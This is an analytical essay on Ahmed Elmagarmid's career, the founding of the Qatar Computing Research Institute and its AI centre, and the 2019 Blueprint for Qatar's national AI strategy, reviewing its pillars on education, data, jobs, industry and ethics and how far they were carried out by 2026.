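# Ahmed Elmagarmid and the Blueprint for Qatar's National AI Strategy

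## Elmagarmid's career and the founding of QCRI, to 2018

Ahmed K. Elmagarmid, born in Libya in 1954, is a Qatari computer scientist and the founding director of the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), a national research institute in Doha. He became known for his database research. His place in AI policy comes from a blueprint for a national artificial intelligence strategy ("the Blueprint"), which QCRI published in February 2019 and the Qatari government adopted that October.

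How much of the Blueprint is Elmagarmid's own work is less clear than is usually suggested. Chauhan (2019), in *QCAI releases National AI Strategy for Qatar*, credits the drafting to the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence (QCAI), a group inside QCRI. WISH's *Dr. Ahmed K. Elmagarmid*, an official biography written for a health summit that Qatar Foundation runs, credits him with guiding the work and with advising the ministry on putting an AI strategy into practice. He is connected to the document through his roles as head of the institute and government adviser, which do not make him its author.

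Qatar Foundation is a private non-profit organisation, chaired by Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, that pays for much of the country's higher education and research. Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) is a member of the foundation, and QCRI is now part of HBKU, though in its first years it reported directly to the foundation. "The ministry" is the Ministry of Transport and Communications, whose communications work later passed to a separate Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. QCRI is not a government department, and its publications become state policy only if the government adopts them.

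Qatar National Vision 2030, the state's long-term plan for moving from a gas-based economy to a knowledge-based one, underlies all of them. In a 2018 statement of why QCRI wanted an AI centre, HBKU gives the plan's four headings as economic, social, human and environmental development. The economic heading matters most here, because the argument for QCRI from the start was that a knowledge-based economy needs people and institutions that produce knowledge.

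### From Ohio to Doha

Elmagarmid earned his first degree at the University of Dayton in 1977, then a master's (1981) and a doctorate (1985) at Ohio State University. He taught at Pennsylvania State University before moving in 1988 to Purdue University in Indiana, where he was based for about two decades. That same year he won a Presidential Young Investigator award from the US National Science Foundation, according to HBKU's *Dr. Ahmed Elmagarmid*. At Purdue he founded the Cyber Center, an interdisciplinary computing centre that, according to WISH, later received the largest single grant in the university's history. He also served as a chief scientist at Hewlett-Packard while the company was taking over its rival Compaq.

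Elmagarmid has a standing among database researchers that is independent of his role in Qatar. HBKU's research profile *Dr. Ahmed Khalifa Elmagarmid*, which runs to 2026, lists six books, more than 180 papers, eight patents and 39,943 citations. It also lists a 2019 contributions award from SIGMOD, the main professional body for database research.

### Hassan and Hasan

Elmagarmid spent most of his research life on the problem of querying several databases at once. Organisations usually have more than one, built by different people at different times. *Duplicate Record Detection* (Elmagarmid, Ipeirotis and Verykios, 2006) separates two reasons why such queries go wrong, structural and lexical heterogeneity. Structural heterogeneity means that the databases have different fields. For example, one may keep an address in a single field while another splits it into street, city and postcode.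 The survey is about lexical heterogeneity, where the fields match but the contents differ, as with "44 W. 4th St." and "44 West Fourth Street".

Suppose two clinics with no shared patient numbers merge their files. One file has a patient named Hassan, the other has a patient named Hasan, and the clinics need to determine whether they are the same person. The example and its figures are invented, but the method comes from the survey.

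A first step is to measure how far apart the spellings are. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one into the other. Hassan and Hasan are at distance 1, because deleting one "s" from Hassan gives Hasan. But Hasan and Hakan are also at distance 1, and they are different names, so a small distance isn't enough to justify merging two spellings. Other measures have flaws too. Soundex, an old scheme that codes surnames by the sound of their consonants, correctly gives Hassan and Hasan the same code, H250, but it also gives that code to Hakan.

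So the name alone will not settle it, and the next step is to bring in the other fields. Write x for the pattern of agreement between the two records: surname within one edit, same date of birth, and so on. Let M be the set of pairs that really are one person and U the set of pairs that are not. The rule that makes the fewest errors is to merge when

p(x|M) / p(x|U) ≥ p(U) / p(M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often this pattern appears among true matches than among non-matches. The right side is how many times more common non-matches are than matches overall. Suppose surnames fall within one edit for 95% of true matches and 1% of non-matches, a ratio of 95, and birth dates agree for 98% of true matches and one in 10,000 non-matches, a ratio of 9,800. If the two fields are independent, the ratios multiply to 931,000. If only one pair in 100,000 is a true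 match, the threshold is about 100,000. The surname ratio is far below this threshold, so the clinics should keep the records separate on the surname alone, but the combined ratio is above it, so they should merge the records when the birth dates also agree.

But at those numbers roughly one such merger in ten would still be wrong, and merging two strangers' medical files is much worse than leaving a duplicate in the system. Elmagarmid and colleagues therefore set out a second rule that weighs errors by the harm they do. If a false merger is twenty times as harmful as a missed duplicate, and correct decisions do no harm, the threshold rises twentyfold to about two million, and the same two records now stay separate. Pairs near the threshold can instead go to a person for "clerical review", an option the statisticians Fellegi and Sunter had proposed decades earlier.

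All of these rules came from other researchers. Elmagarmid and his co-authors brought together fifty years of work that statisticians, database researchers and AI researchers had been doing under different names, among them "record linkage", "merge-purge" and "database hardening". They acknowledged that the probabilities in the formula are very rarely known in practice, and that no single measure of similarity works best on every data set.

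Much of what they surveyed was already machine learning. One system they describe, ALIAS, learns from a small set of labelled pairs, sorts the obvious cases automatically and refers only the uncertain pairs to a human for labelling. This partly explains how a database researcher came to run an AI centre without greatly changing subject. In *Impetus for QCAI*, a signed blog post, Elmagarmid (2018) treats AI as the latest form of the old job of getting useful insight out of data with good algorithms and enough hardware. He thought techniques that had "been around for decades" suddenly looked more powerful because computing and storage had become so cheap.

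### An institute on paper

From 2006 Elmagarmid advised Qatar Foundation on a research initiative led by Arab scientists working abroad. According to HBKU, he sat on the committee of expatriates that planned the foundation's research programmes and started its three national institutes, for computing (QCRI), biomedicine, and energy and the environment. The foundation already paid for academic research through one fund and helped companies develop products through its science park, but it had nobody in between working on large computing problems that Qatar needed solved. QCRI was meant to fill that gap, and in 2010 the foundation appointed Elmagarmid to run it. *Keeping Arabic Alive and Thriving in the Digital Age*, an admiring profile from Qatar Foundation, describes the institute as having "existed only on paper" when he took over.

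QCRI's first research areas were data analysis, internet computing, high-performance computing, bioinformatics and Arabic language technology. Data analysis was Elmagarmid's own field, and Arabic language technology was the area where a new institute in Doha had the most obvious advantage over older institutes in the United States.

In October 2012 QCRI signed an agreement with the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which MIT News describes as the university's largest interdepartmental research laboratory. Sheikha Moza witnessed the signing. The agreement was for seven years and gave the two sides shared rights to what they invented, according to the press release, Zawya's *Agreement calls for joint IP rights and patent recognition* (2012). MIT CSAIL's *Our Research* lists the subjects as database management, Arabic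 language technology, social computing and data visualisation. By the fourth year there were eight main projects, each with leaders from both institutions, according to Gulf Times' *QCRI MIT lab to hold meeting*, and the partners were also using the programme to train young researchers for Qatar.

After six years, Elmagarmid told MIT CSAIL that the collaboration had "very much exceeded all of our expectations". Directors of expensive partnerships tend to praise them, so the remark is weak evidence of whether it was worthwhile. The arrangement does show how he meant to build QCRI. He tied its scientists to an established laboratory, project by project, on subjects that Qatar had some reason to care about, rather than waiting for a local research community to grow.

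The Arabic work is easier to judge, because other people can run the software. In written Arabic, several small words are attached to longer ones. "And our book", for example, is written as one word, *wktabna*, and a search engine looking for "book" will miss it unless software first splits the word into its parts, a step called segmentation. Darwish and Mubarak (2016) presented QCRI's segmentation tool, Farasa, at a conference on language resources. Farasa ranks the possible ways of splitting a word by how likely each stem, prefix and suffix is, whether the stem appears in a dictionary or a list of names, and whether it fits one of the patterns used to form Arabic words.

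Darwish and Mubarak reported that Farasa matched or beat the two best existing segmenters, QATARA and MADAMIRA, in accuracy. It was also nearly ten times as fast as QATARA and about a hundred times as fast as MADAMIRA, processing a billion words in under five hours. For someone preparing a large collection of web text, that speed determines whether the job is practical. Darwish and Mubarak also released the code as open source.

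Qatar Foundation refers to Elmagarmid's "work on Farasa and Fanar". Fanar is a family of Arabic language models that QCRI launched in December 2024. The description overstates his role in Farasa, since Darwish and Mubarak wrote the paper and Elmagarmid ran the institute that kept funding Arabic tools.

QCRI also built Arabic speech-to-text software, which Al Jazeera used, and in 2016 it made a deal with the British company Speechmatics to sell its Arabic transcription technology abroad. HBKU and WISH both credit Elmagarmid with developing several software systems that later became startups, but neither biography names one or gives a date, so we can't tell from them how much business QCRI's own research had produced by 2018.

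### Health data and higher education

Elmagarmid has also held posts in Qatar outside QCRI. A WISH biography from 2020 or later lists seats on the boards of Sidra Medicine (a hospital), Qatar's science park and MEEZA (a cloud computing provider), and on the founding committee of the national genome programme, but does not give their start dates. He also founded a cybersecurity laboratory that advises the government. Several of these bodies hold sensitive data or sell storage for it.

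*Developing public policy to advance the use of big data* (Heitmueller, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) is an early sign of Elmagarmid's views on the use of such data. The paper, published in *Health Affairs*, is about what governments should settle before they open medical records for analysis. Elmagarmid was the fourth of six authors, alongside Alex Pentland of MIT and the British surgeon Ara Darzi. They sorted health data by type and by who should have access to it, asked policy makers to set clear objectives, and used a then-recent British policy experiment to illustrate the obstacles.

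The paper argues for more sharing and treats public reluctance as something to overcome. It concedes that sharing health data is "difficult, expensive, and controversial", and argues that the case for it "can be won only by providing reallife examples" of better care. Because the paper has six authors, I would be cautious about treating it as a guide to Elmagarmid's own thinking, but he was willing to sign his name to the position that the benefits come first and people will accept the use of their data once they can see what it is for. That position leaves open what to do about patients who have seen the examples and still object.

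By 2018 he had taken up a second cause, remaking higher education around AI and data science. He returned to Ohio State University as a distinguished guest speaker that June. In a blog post the following October, Elmagarmid recalled that at Purdue he had always taught that algorithms, data structures and programming languages must be joined to applications. He was now impressed that researchers in other disciplines were building AI into their own methods. If that is right, AI should no longer be taught only to computer scientists, and a university that keeps it inside one department is preparing most of its students badly. The Blueprint's later recommendations for schools and universities reflect much the same idea.

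### QCAI opens

In 2018 QCRI announced an AI centre, first called the QCRI Center for Artificial Intelligence and renamed the Qatar Center for Artificial Intelligence by its launch. HBKU promised research, teaching programmes from kindergarten to university, and guidelines for using AI "in a manner consistent with local cultural norms". The centre opened on 9 September with a lecture by Michael Wooldridge, then head of computer science at Oxford and a member of QCRI's scientific advisory committee. HBKU's *Oxford University's Computing Chief to Attend Launch of QCRI's Artificial Intelligence Center* lists the lecture as "Artificial Intelligence: What Little We Know".

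HBKU's unsigned statement of the case for the centre relies on a historical analogy. According to the statement, China and India's combined share of world output fell from 45% in 1700 to 5% by 1950 after they missed the industrial revolution, and countries that miss the AI revolution will decline in the same way, so Qatar must be more than "a consumer of AI". The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the same passage also attributes the decline to imperialism and gives no reason to think that a country of Qatar's size can alter the course of AI by investing in it. The government in Doha was probably influenced more by the events of June 2017, when several of Qatar's neighbours cut ties and closed their borders to it after what the statement calls a "data attack" on the country's information infrastructure. After that, the government would have needed little persuading that it should control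 some of its own technology.

The statement also raises ethical questions without answering them, including whether a machine should decide who gets a scarce organ, who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, and where a government should draw the line between the benefits of AI and privacy. One question is specific to the Gulf. Qatar depends on migrant labour, and AI may reduce the need for it. The statement raises the question of whether the resulting fall in population would be good or bad for Qatar's economy, but not of what would happen to the migrants.

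Elmagarmid's own post, dated 2 October 2018, is more practical. QCRI was already doing a lot of machine learning work, including Artificial Intelligence for Digital Response, a well-regarded system that sorts social media messages during disasters. He argued that a single name for this work would help QCRI recruit and approach outside partners. QCAI was also meant to bring together the country's scattered AI efforts, help Qatar and the region keep up with the technology, and develop a "national strategy for AI" for the public and private sectors. He named food security, transport, health care and cybersecurity as the first areas to work on, and invited readers to a meeting on food security two days later.

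In the post, Elmagarmid presents the strategy as one of the centre's own aims and mentions no government commission for it. He argues that QCRI's expertise can best help Qatar "take its rightful place in the emerging AI economy". QCAI released the finished document four months later, on 7 February 2019, as advice to the country's leadership.

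## The 2019 Blueprint on education, data, jobs and industry

The Blueprint, QCAI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Qatar*, names no author. Before the government adopted it, Sanjay Chawla, QCRI's research director for data analytics, presented it to the press with two fellow directors, Ashraf Aboulnaga and Stephan Vogel. TechTalks' *How Qatar plans to become a global leader in artificial intelligence* quotes all three but does not mention Elmagarmid. WISE's *Ahmed Elmagarmid*, a biography from Qatar Foundation's education summit, credits him with guiding the work, as WISH does.

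The Ministry of Transport and Communications also claimed some credit for the Blueprint. On 29 October 2019 its minister, Jassim bin Saif al-Sulaiti, announced the Blueprint as the national strategy at QITCOM, Qatar's largest technology conference. He said "we have developed" it with QCRI and experts from foreign universities (HBKU, 2019). A later summary, Digital Watch's *Qatar's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (2019)*, lists the ministry as the author. But QCAI had released the text as its own advice eight months before the announcement, and Chauhan (2020), in *Impact of AI on Qatar's Job Market*, again credited QCAI with the drafting.

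That day, Elmagarmid told Gulf Times (2019) that QCRI was "honoured to have our blueprint accepted" and that the blueprint's six pillars covered the areas in which AI contributes. He also said that Qatar could "lead by example" in moving to an AI+X future, QCAI's label for a future in which AI is part of every field of activity. In neither statement did he single out a recommendation or commit anyone to carrying one out.

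The pillars' names vary between versions. The chapter on business is "New Business and Economic Opportunities" in the body of the Blueprint, "Knowledge Economy" in its summary and "Wealth Creation" in the release notice. The content also differs at one point. In the notice, Chauhan called on the government to appoint a task force on the future of the workforce, but the Blueprint does not recommend one.

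### Producer and consumer

QCAI argued for a strategy because it expected AI businesses to follow a "winner takes all" pattern. Good software can come from anywhere and spread everywhere, so a country with the second-best product may sell very little. QCAI concluded that Qatar had to excel in a few niches. It gave the country two roles, as a producer of world-class AI in areas of national interest and as an "efficient consumer" of AI, with educated citizens, sound laws and ethical guidelines.

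A winner-takes-all market hurts most small producers. A country of 2.5 million people should expect to lose in most of the markets it enters, and might do better as a consumer, buying from the winners. The winner-takes-all premise supports QCAI's case only in niches where Qatar has something its rivals can't easily get, such as detailed records from its own gas fields.

By April 2021 Elmagarmid, as third of five authors, had published a more modest version in *An AI-Enabled Future for Qatar and the Region*, a three-page article in Communications of the ACM (a magazine for computer scientists). Aboulnaga, Chawla and colleagues (2021) expected Qatar to remain a "net importer of AI technology for the foreseeable future", though they still saw room for exports from a few niches.

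Later evidence also suggests that Qatar has done better at using AI than at building it. Microsoft data for early 2026 put Qatar among the top ten countries for everyday use of AI, according to Qatar News Agency's *How Qatar Is Positioning Itself Among World's Leading Artificial Intelligence Economies* (2026). Middle East Eye judged Qatar slower than Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates at building the technology.

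The Blueprint has no deadlines and no budget, though QCAI wrote that the plan would need "significant investments" in education and retraining. This makes its success hard to judge, since almost any government AI programme will fit under one of its six broad pillars. A later policy that matches a recommendation wasn't necessarily caused by the Blueprint.

### Schools, retraining and residency

In the first pillar, on people, QCAI wanted AI in the curriculum at every level and in every discipline. Its most original suggestions were for schools. Because AI systems usually give their recommendations as probabilities, QCAI wanted children to learn to make decisions under uncertainty. For example, if a well-calibrated system gives its answers an 80% probability of being right, pupils should expect about one in five to be wrong. QCAI also wanted pupils to practise rejecting AI advice that clearly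 conflicts with common sense. That was a sensible lesson for 2019, although common sense is least reliable on questions where the system has more information than the pupil.

For adults, QCAI proposed apprenticeships within degree programmes, boot camps for workers whose jobs AI might replace, and training for executives. It also proposed competitive incentives and fast-track residency to bring in talent from abroad.

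In *Qatar plots its AI future*, Sevan Araz (2020) of the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, called luring top researchers to Qatar from rich American and European universities "a dim prospect". His reason was that Qatar spent only about half a percent of its GDP on research and development, according to a 2015 survey. He thought more research money and foreign partnerships would help.

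QCRI doesn't seem to have answered Araz directly. Vogel had come closest earlier, when he told TechTalks that the institute had hired well-known people at the start and that "good people want to work with good people". He added that Qatar could compete on pay. His evidence is good, but it comes from a single well-funded institute. Araz was asking about a whole country, where a researcher also needs other possible employers.

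The government's most visible progress on the Blueprint's recommendations has been in schools. AIEOU's *Charting Qatar's AI-Enabled Learning Agenda*, a rather promotional guest post for an Oxford University education group, reports that pupils now learn the basics of AI in Grade 6. For the 2026–27 school year, the education ministry added AI and data science at the primary, preparatory and secondary stages, according to Middle East AI News. In August 2026 the ministry's curriculum director, Sara Issa Al Sharim, described lessons that move from programming to AI and robotics and teach pupils to check digital output. Checking output is close to QCAI's idea of rejecting bad advice, though she did not mention probability.

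By her figures, the new AI lessons reach only about 44% of students. In Qatar News Agency's *Education Ministry Advances Curriculum Development Ahead of New Academic Year*, she counts 154,564 students in government schools, who follow the whole national curriculum, and 193,500 in private schools, who take only Arabic, Islamic studies and Qatari history from it. Private schools choose what else to teach, so whether their students learn about AI depends on the school.

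Qatar also trains adults. *Artificial Intelligence in Qatar* (Yuan, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff paper, describes a programme with Microsoft that aimed to train 50,000 people in digital skills by 2025. The communications ministry finished the second edition of its AI course for executives in September 2026, according to Gulf Times' *MCIT wraps up AI Executive Leadership Programme* (2026). The following month, the Amir ratified a decision creating a permanent training department in the ministry, along with a National Centre for AI, according to Gulf Times' *MCIT to reorganise structure* (2026).

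The government has done part of what QCAI asked on residency. Aboulnaga and colleagues had asked for fast-track visas for AI engineers. Deloitte's *Qatar Immigration news* describes a programme called Mustaqel, which offers five-year permits to entrepreneurs and "talent". In 2026 the government also announced ten-year visas for entrepreneurs and executives, but Varghese (2026) notes in *Qatar's new 10-year residency* that ordinary professionals cannot apply for them. An AI engineer who is neither an entrepreneur nor an executive is therefore ineligible for the ten-year visa and would have to qualify as "talent" for the five-year permit.

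### Data from a small country

Modern AI learns from large amounts of data, and Qatar has few people to collect data about. QCAI's main recommendations under its second pillar are that the government set up a data strategy office and lead a diplomatic effort to share data among countries with small populations. The office would write rules for sharing data, which could be compulsory for public bodies. QCAI thought that without more sharing between countries, Qatar would be unable to build AI products that earn money abroad.

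If a disease affects one person in 10,000, Qatar has about 250 cases, which is very few for training a diagnostic system. An alliance of ten countries that size would have about 2,500 between them.

But pooling works only if the partners' data are alike, and elsewhere in the Blueprint QCAI values Qatar's data for being unusual. Marriage between relatives is common in the local population, which makes the national genome data "highly unique", so other countries' records are a poor substitute. QCAI also wanted the release of the genome data to be "strategically guided", and a country that guards its best data will have trouble persuading others to share theirs. The Blueprint doesn't address this, and it leaves the conflict between sharing and privacy mostly to its sixth pillar, on ethics.

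Araz also took the shortage of data seriously and suggested agreements with individual countries, like the one the United Arab Emirates signed with India in 2018. A year later, Aboulnaga and colleagues kept the idea of a coalition but narrowed its purpose to getting small nations heard in international talks on data exchange. They pointed to Qatar's hosting of the 2001 world trade talks and to a World Health Organization drug trial that had pooled data on more than 12,000 COVID-19 patients in thirty countries. The trial shows that countries will share data in an emergency for a purpose they all support, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so to help Qatar build exports.

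Qatar now has something like the data office. The government created a National Planning Council in 2024, and in May 2025 the council launched a data strategy with 128 projects over three years, according to the Government Communications Office's *National Planning Council launches National Data and Statistics Strategy*. The council has since issued a national data policy, and its open data platform holds more than 1,100 datasets, according to Qatar News Agency's *National Planning Council Secretary-General Unveils Revamped Open Data Platform*. The council's main concern is government statistics, so it is a broader body than QCAI had in mind, and it was created about five years after the adoption.

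There is no public sign of the small-country alliance. The closest thing is a 2025 series of workshops with Britain, which does not have a small population. According to Queen Mary University of London, the workshops covered data sharing among other subjects. HBKU launched an international alliance in 2026, but it is on AI ethics.

### Whose jobs?

The third pillar starts from a threat to Qatari citizens' jobs. QCAI described Qataris as "overwhelmingly employed" in administrative white-collar work, which AI can do more easily than manual work such as bricklaying. Its own figures suggest a smaller problem. In 2016, 23% of working Qatari men and 28% of working Qatari women held clerical posts, so about three-quarters of working Qataris would keep their jobs even if AI eliminated every one of those posts. Qataris made up some 10% of 2.5 million residents, or about 250,000 people. That total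 includes children and pensioners, so the number of clerks at risk must be well below a quarter of it, or 62,500. A state as rich as Qatar could retrain that many people or simply keep paying them.

QCAI offers nursing as a hopeful example. International standards assign each nurse one to six patients. Machines could take over routine work such as checking vital signs and delivering medication, while nurses would keep the human side of the job. According to QCAI, hospitals could then admit more patients per nurse, give better care and create "knowledge-intensive jobs", all of which would help Qatar's medical tourism industry.

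Some invented numbers show where this gets difficult. Take a ward with 60 patients and ten nurses, each working a twelve-hour shift. Every patient gets two hours of a nurse's time. Let 40% of that, or 48 minutes, be routine work that a machine can do, which leaves 72 minutes of human care. The hospital can now go one of two ways:

- It can keep human care at 72 minutes per patient. Each nurse then looks after ten patients, and the ward needs six nurses instead of ten.
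- It can keep all ten nurses. Each patient then gets the full two hours of human care.

The hospital can mix the two, but it can't use the same saved hour for both. If it takes the whole gain as efficiency, it will keep all ten nurses only if the number of patients rises from 60 to 100. QCAI relied on medical tourism to bring in the extra patients but didn't estimate how many would come.

The chapter discusses the other 90% of residents mainly as a labour cost. QCAI observed that a labour-intensive method often costs less than an AI system because employers can import cheap labour. It recommended paying businesses to adopt AI and "resist the temptation of using low-cost labor". For example, if a system costs 100,000 riyals a year and replaces four workers who cost 80,000 between them, a subsidy of a little over 20,000 would make the system cheaper, and the state would be paying to end four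 jobs. QCAI's recommendation on training is for "Qatari citizens", and it proposed nothing for workers displaced in this way.

QCRI returned to the subject in November 2020 with a white paper, QCAI's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Qatar's Labor Market*. Elmagarmid was not on the research team, which HBKU's *AI Impact on Qatar's Labor Market* names as Chawla, Amin Sadeghi and Ji Lucas. The team wanted to measure how much of the country's work existing AI could do, and used patents as a record of its capabilities.

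The team collected over three million US patents, half of them related to AI. They turned each patent's text into a list of 300 numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then trained a model to predict a patent's official subject categories from those numbers. Next they gave the model some 20,000 descriptions of work tasks from a US government database, as if each task were a patent. A task's score is the total probability that the model assigns to AI-related categories:

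score(task) = Σ p(category | task), summed over the AI categories

For instance, if the model gives a task a 50% probability of belonging to one AI category, 20% for another and 30% for plumbing, the task scores 0.7. A job's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores. The team then used Qatar's labour surveys to combine the jobs into sectors.

The team estimated that AI could automate 46.5% of the tasks in Qatar's jobs, or 39.4% by an earlier method from Stanford. The effort saved would equal 670,064 full-time jobs held by expatriates and 49,764 held by Qataris. The team stressed that these were not forecasts of jobs lost, and called full automation "neither likely, nor desirable". Qataris account for about 7% of the saved effort but 5% of the workforce, so by this measure the average Qatari worker is about 1.4 times as exposed to automation as the average expatriate.

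I would not put much weight on the 46.5%. The score measures how much the description of a task resembles AI patents, and treating that as the share of work a machine can do requires a big assumption. The method also assumes that a job in Doha consists of the same tasks as the American job with the same title. Patents also reflect past technology. Counselling patients about their medicines and side effects scored "very low" in the team's table for nurse practitioners, two years before ChatGPT. Chawla later told The Peninsula that people in many of Qatar's white-collar jobs were already using generative AI.

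The team's argument about inequality is more troubling. Many countries fear that AI will bring growth but also increase inequality. In the white paper, the team calls this trade-off "unlikely to hold in Qatar", because 95% of the workforce are expatriates with a high turnover. Chawla told HBKU much the same thing. On this reasoning, a migrant who loses a job goes home or moves on, and so doesn't add to inequality in Qatar. That may be true of Qatar's statistics, but the migrant is still out of work, and any family living on the wages loses that income. The team did also recommend unemployment insurance, counselling and retraining for workers in general, which is more than the Blueprint had offered.

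For Qatari citizens, Aboulnaga and colleagues argued, the choice between AI and jobs would "not be that stark", because most are "overeducated and underemployed". A graduate who can move to a better job loses little when a dull one is automated. This is QCRI's best argument for optimism, and Elmagarmid signed it. But it depends on the clerks being graduates and on better jobs being available to them. The Blueprint put the share of economically active Qataris with a university education at nearly 40%, which is high by world standards but not a majority.

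In 2025, Yuan drew on IMF methods to separate jobs that AI is likely to assist from jobs it is likely to replace, and found that the people most at risk are largely not graduates.

Among working Qataris, 93% had jobs exposed to AI, compared with 33% of other workers. About 35% of the exposed Qatari jobs were at risk of replacement, or roughly a third of all jobs held by Qataris. Most of the Qataris at risk are clerks, and 75% of Qatari clerks have only a secondary education. Yuan still expected AI to bring Qatar more opportunities than risks, partly because a mostly expatriate workforce is easy to adjust.

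Little has come of the jobs recommendations. The government announced a $2.5 billion package of incentives for AI and digital investment in May 2024, but Yuan does not describe any of it as a reward for giving up cheap labour. QCRI planned a website, AI Together, where workers could look up their job's score and find courses. The scoring system reached the public at the 2022 World Cup as an iPad game in which fans guessed how exposed their jobs were. In Al-Sulaiti's *FIFA World Cup Fans Learn More about Future Impact of AI on Jobs and Employment*, Elmagarmid says QCRI had "spearheaded work on AI and its effect on the workforce" and was excited to share it.

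### Business and the chosen fields

QCAI intended the fourth pillar to make Qatar an attractive place to register an AI company. It asked for stable regulation, incentives, strong computing infrastructure and a role for Qatar in setting international standards. It also suggested that the government use AI in its own services first, so that businesses dealing with the government would have to catch up.

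Money and infrastructure have followed, most of it since 2022. Microsoft opened a data-centre region in Qatar in 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from Qatar's International Media Office. In December 2025 the sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Qai (Qatar News Agency, 2025). The government has also added AI to Hukoomi, its online services portal. Yuan notes that the model came from OpenAI, so Hukoomi is a success for Qatar as a consumer of AI. Stable regulation is less advanced. Alagos (2026), in *'Qatar's strategic AI blueprint sparks competitive edge'*, reports on a regional study in which formal rules were still expected in 2026 or 2027, so a company registering in Doha today can't be sure what those rules will require.

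In the fifth pillar QCAI set out when Qatar should build its own AI instead of buying it. It should do so where the need is local, where Qatar could lead the world, or where the system is so sensitive that Qatar must control it. QCAI chose six fields:

- **Arabic**, where QCRI already had speech and text tools in use.
- **National security**, including cyber defence and the analysis of social media for threats.
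- **Medicine**, using the national genome data to tailor treatment.
- **Transport**, with the 2022 World Cup as a chance to collect data and try out ideas.
- **Food**, including simulations of how to keep supplies moving during a regional disruption.
- **Oil and gas**, where operating data could help predict when equipment will fail.

Security and food make the most sense because the border closures of 2017 gave Qatar good reason not to depend on its neighbours. Oil and gas has the best commercial case, because Qatar's companies own the data and would be the first customers. Medicine is more doubtful. The genome data are valuable for treating Qataris, but the more unusual they are, the less certain it is that a system trained on them will work for patients elsewhere.

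QCRI has gone furthest in Arabic, with the launch of Fanar in 2024. For food and for oil and gas, AIEOU's guest post lists publicly funded research projects on forecasting crop yields and maintaining equipment, but no exported products. In February 2026 the communications ministry and the national research council started a joint fund for researchers and startups, "Artificial Intelligence for Qatar" (Johnson, 2026, *Qatar unveils national AI programme to accelerate research and economic growth*). Araz had recommended more such research funding six years earlier.

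## Ethics, regulation and the AI Committee, 2019 to 2026

Pillar six of the Blueprint, on ethics and public policy, is one page long. QCAI began by observing that AI systems pick up the biases in their data, and that often nobody can explain why a system gave a particular answer. For example, a lending system trained on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers will learn to turn down the same kinds of people they did, and a rejected customer may not be given a reason they could challenge.

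QCAI wanted the government to issue guidelines on explainability, which it defined as the ability to describe an AI system's output in plain language. The level required would depend on the type of decision, but QCAI didn't specify the level for each type. Two projects in the communications ministry's *About the AI Committee* show why the level should vary. One is an AI companion for tourists, and the other checks labour contracts against Qatari law. A tourist can do without an explanation for a bad restaurant recommendation, but a worker whose contract is flagged needs to know which clause caused the problem, because a job may depend on it.

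### Ranking patients for a transplant

QCAI gave the example of a system that decides which patients should get scarce organs. It warned that if the designers rely on data alone, the system may "inadvertently use longevity as a criterion" and rank patients mainly by age.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has one liver and two patients. The first is 30, can wait two years for a transplant, and would live another 35 years after one. The second is 60, will die within three months without a transplant, and would live another 15 years with one. The system, trained on past operations, ranks patients by how long it predicts they will live after surgery. The younger patient gets the liver and the older one dies. If the hospital had treated the older patient first and found a second liver within two years, both would have lived, for a combined total of about 50 years after surgery instead of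 35.

This system gave weight to age because age helps to predict survival, so it favoured younger patients without anyone telling it to. Deleting the age field wouldn't help much, since kidney function and the length of a medical history also give clues to a patient's age.

QCAI used the example to argue for explainability, and a plain explanation would help, since a doctor who reads that a patient came second mainly because of her age can object. But the fault lies in the designers' choice to have the system predict years of survival and leave out urgency, and unbiased data would have produced the same ranking. An explanation also doesn't settle whether age should count. The United States openly uses age as one of four factors when it estimates how long a kidney patient will survive after a transplant, and many people would defend that. QCAI didn't say who should choose the criteria, which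 has to be done before the system ranks anyone.

### Privacy and the other pillars

On privacy, QCAI recommended the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a template for guidelines to protect citizens from "online exploitation". It also wanted the government to build on the ministry's existing guidelines and referred to Qatar's 2016 data privacy law. Much of the GDPR's force comes from its legal status, which lets European regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Guidelines modelled on the GDPR would adopt its principles without these fines.

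One of those principles is that an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely reuse it for another. In pillar two, on data, QCAI wanted Qatar to combine local data so that developers could repurpose it for new applications. Suppose a hospital collects blood-sugar readings to treat diabetics, and a startup wants them for an app it will sell to insurers. Under the GDPR, the startup would normally need the patients' consent or another specific legal ground. Under pillar two, this looks like the kind of reuse the government should make easier. QCAI did say that sharing must be consistent with Qatar's privacy law, and it called people's privacy worries justified, but it gave no rule for cases where reuse and privacy conflict.

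Privacy is harder to protect in the genome data. QCAI suggested combining them with health records, readings from wearable devices "and even social media". Removing names gives weaker protection in a small population where many people marry relatives. First cousins share about an eighth of their DNA on average, and more if their families have intermarried, so a patient who agrees to release a genome also reveals something about cousins who have not agreed.

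QCAI proposed local systems that would detect national security threats by correlating network traffic with social media posts. The European template offers no guidance on this, because the GDPR doesn't cover national security. QCAI listed policing and warfare among the subjects for a future ethics framework, but it proposed no warrants, time limits or outside review for the monitoring.

Elmagarmid had ties to both kinds of data user. He sat on the genome programme's founding committee and advised the Interior Ministry on carrying out its security strategy, according to WISH's *Dr Ahmad K Elmagarmid*.

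A paper Elmagarmid later co-authored makes a good argument for sharing health data. *A Governance Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Qatar* (Chauhan, Chawla and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost no commercial AI system learns from data that represent Qatar's population. A diagnostic system trained mostly on people of European ancestry may miss diseases in patients in Doha. Withholding every hospital record would protect privacy but leave in place the bias that pillar six warns about. This is a strong reason to allow supervised medical research, but it does not support monitoring social media.

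### Local norms and international guidelines

QCAI asked for an ethics framework consistent with both Qatari social, cultural and religious norms and international guidelines. The two often agree, for example that medical diagnoses should be accurate, but they conflict on inheritance. Qatari law follows Islamic rules under which a daughter usually inherits half as much as a son. A court's AI system that calculated these shares correctly would fail an international test of equal treatment between the sexes.

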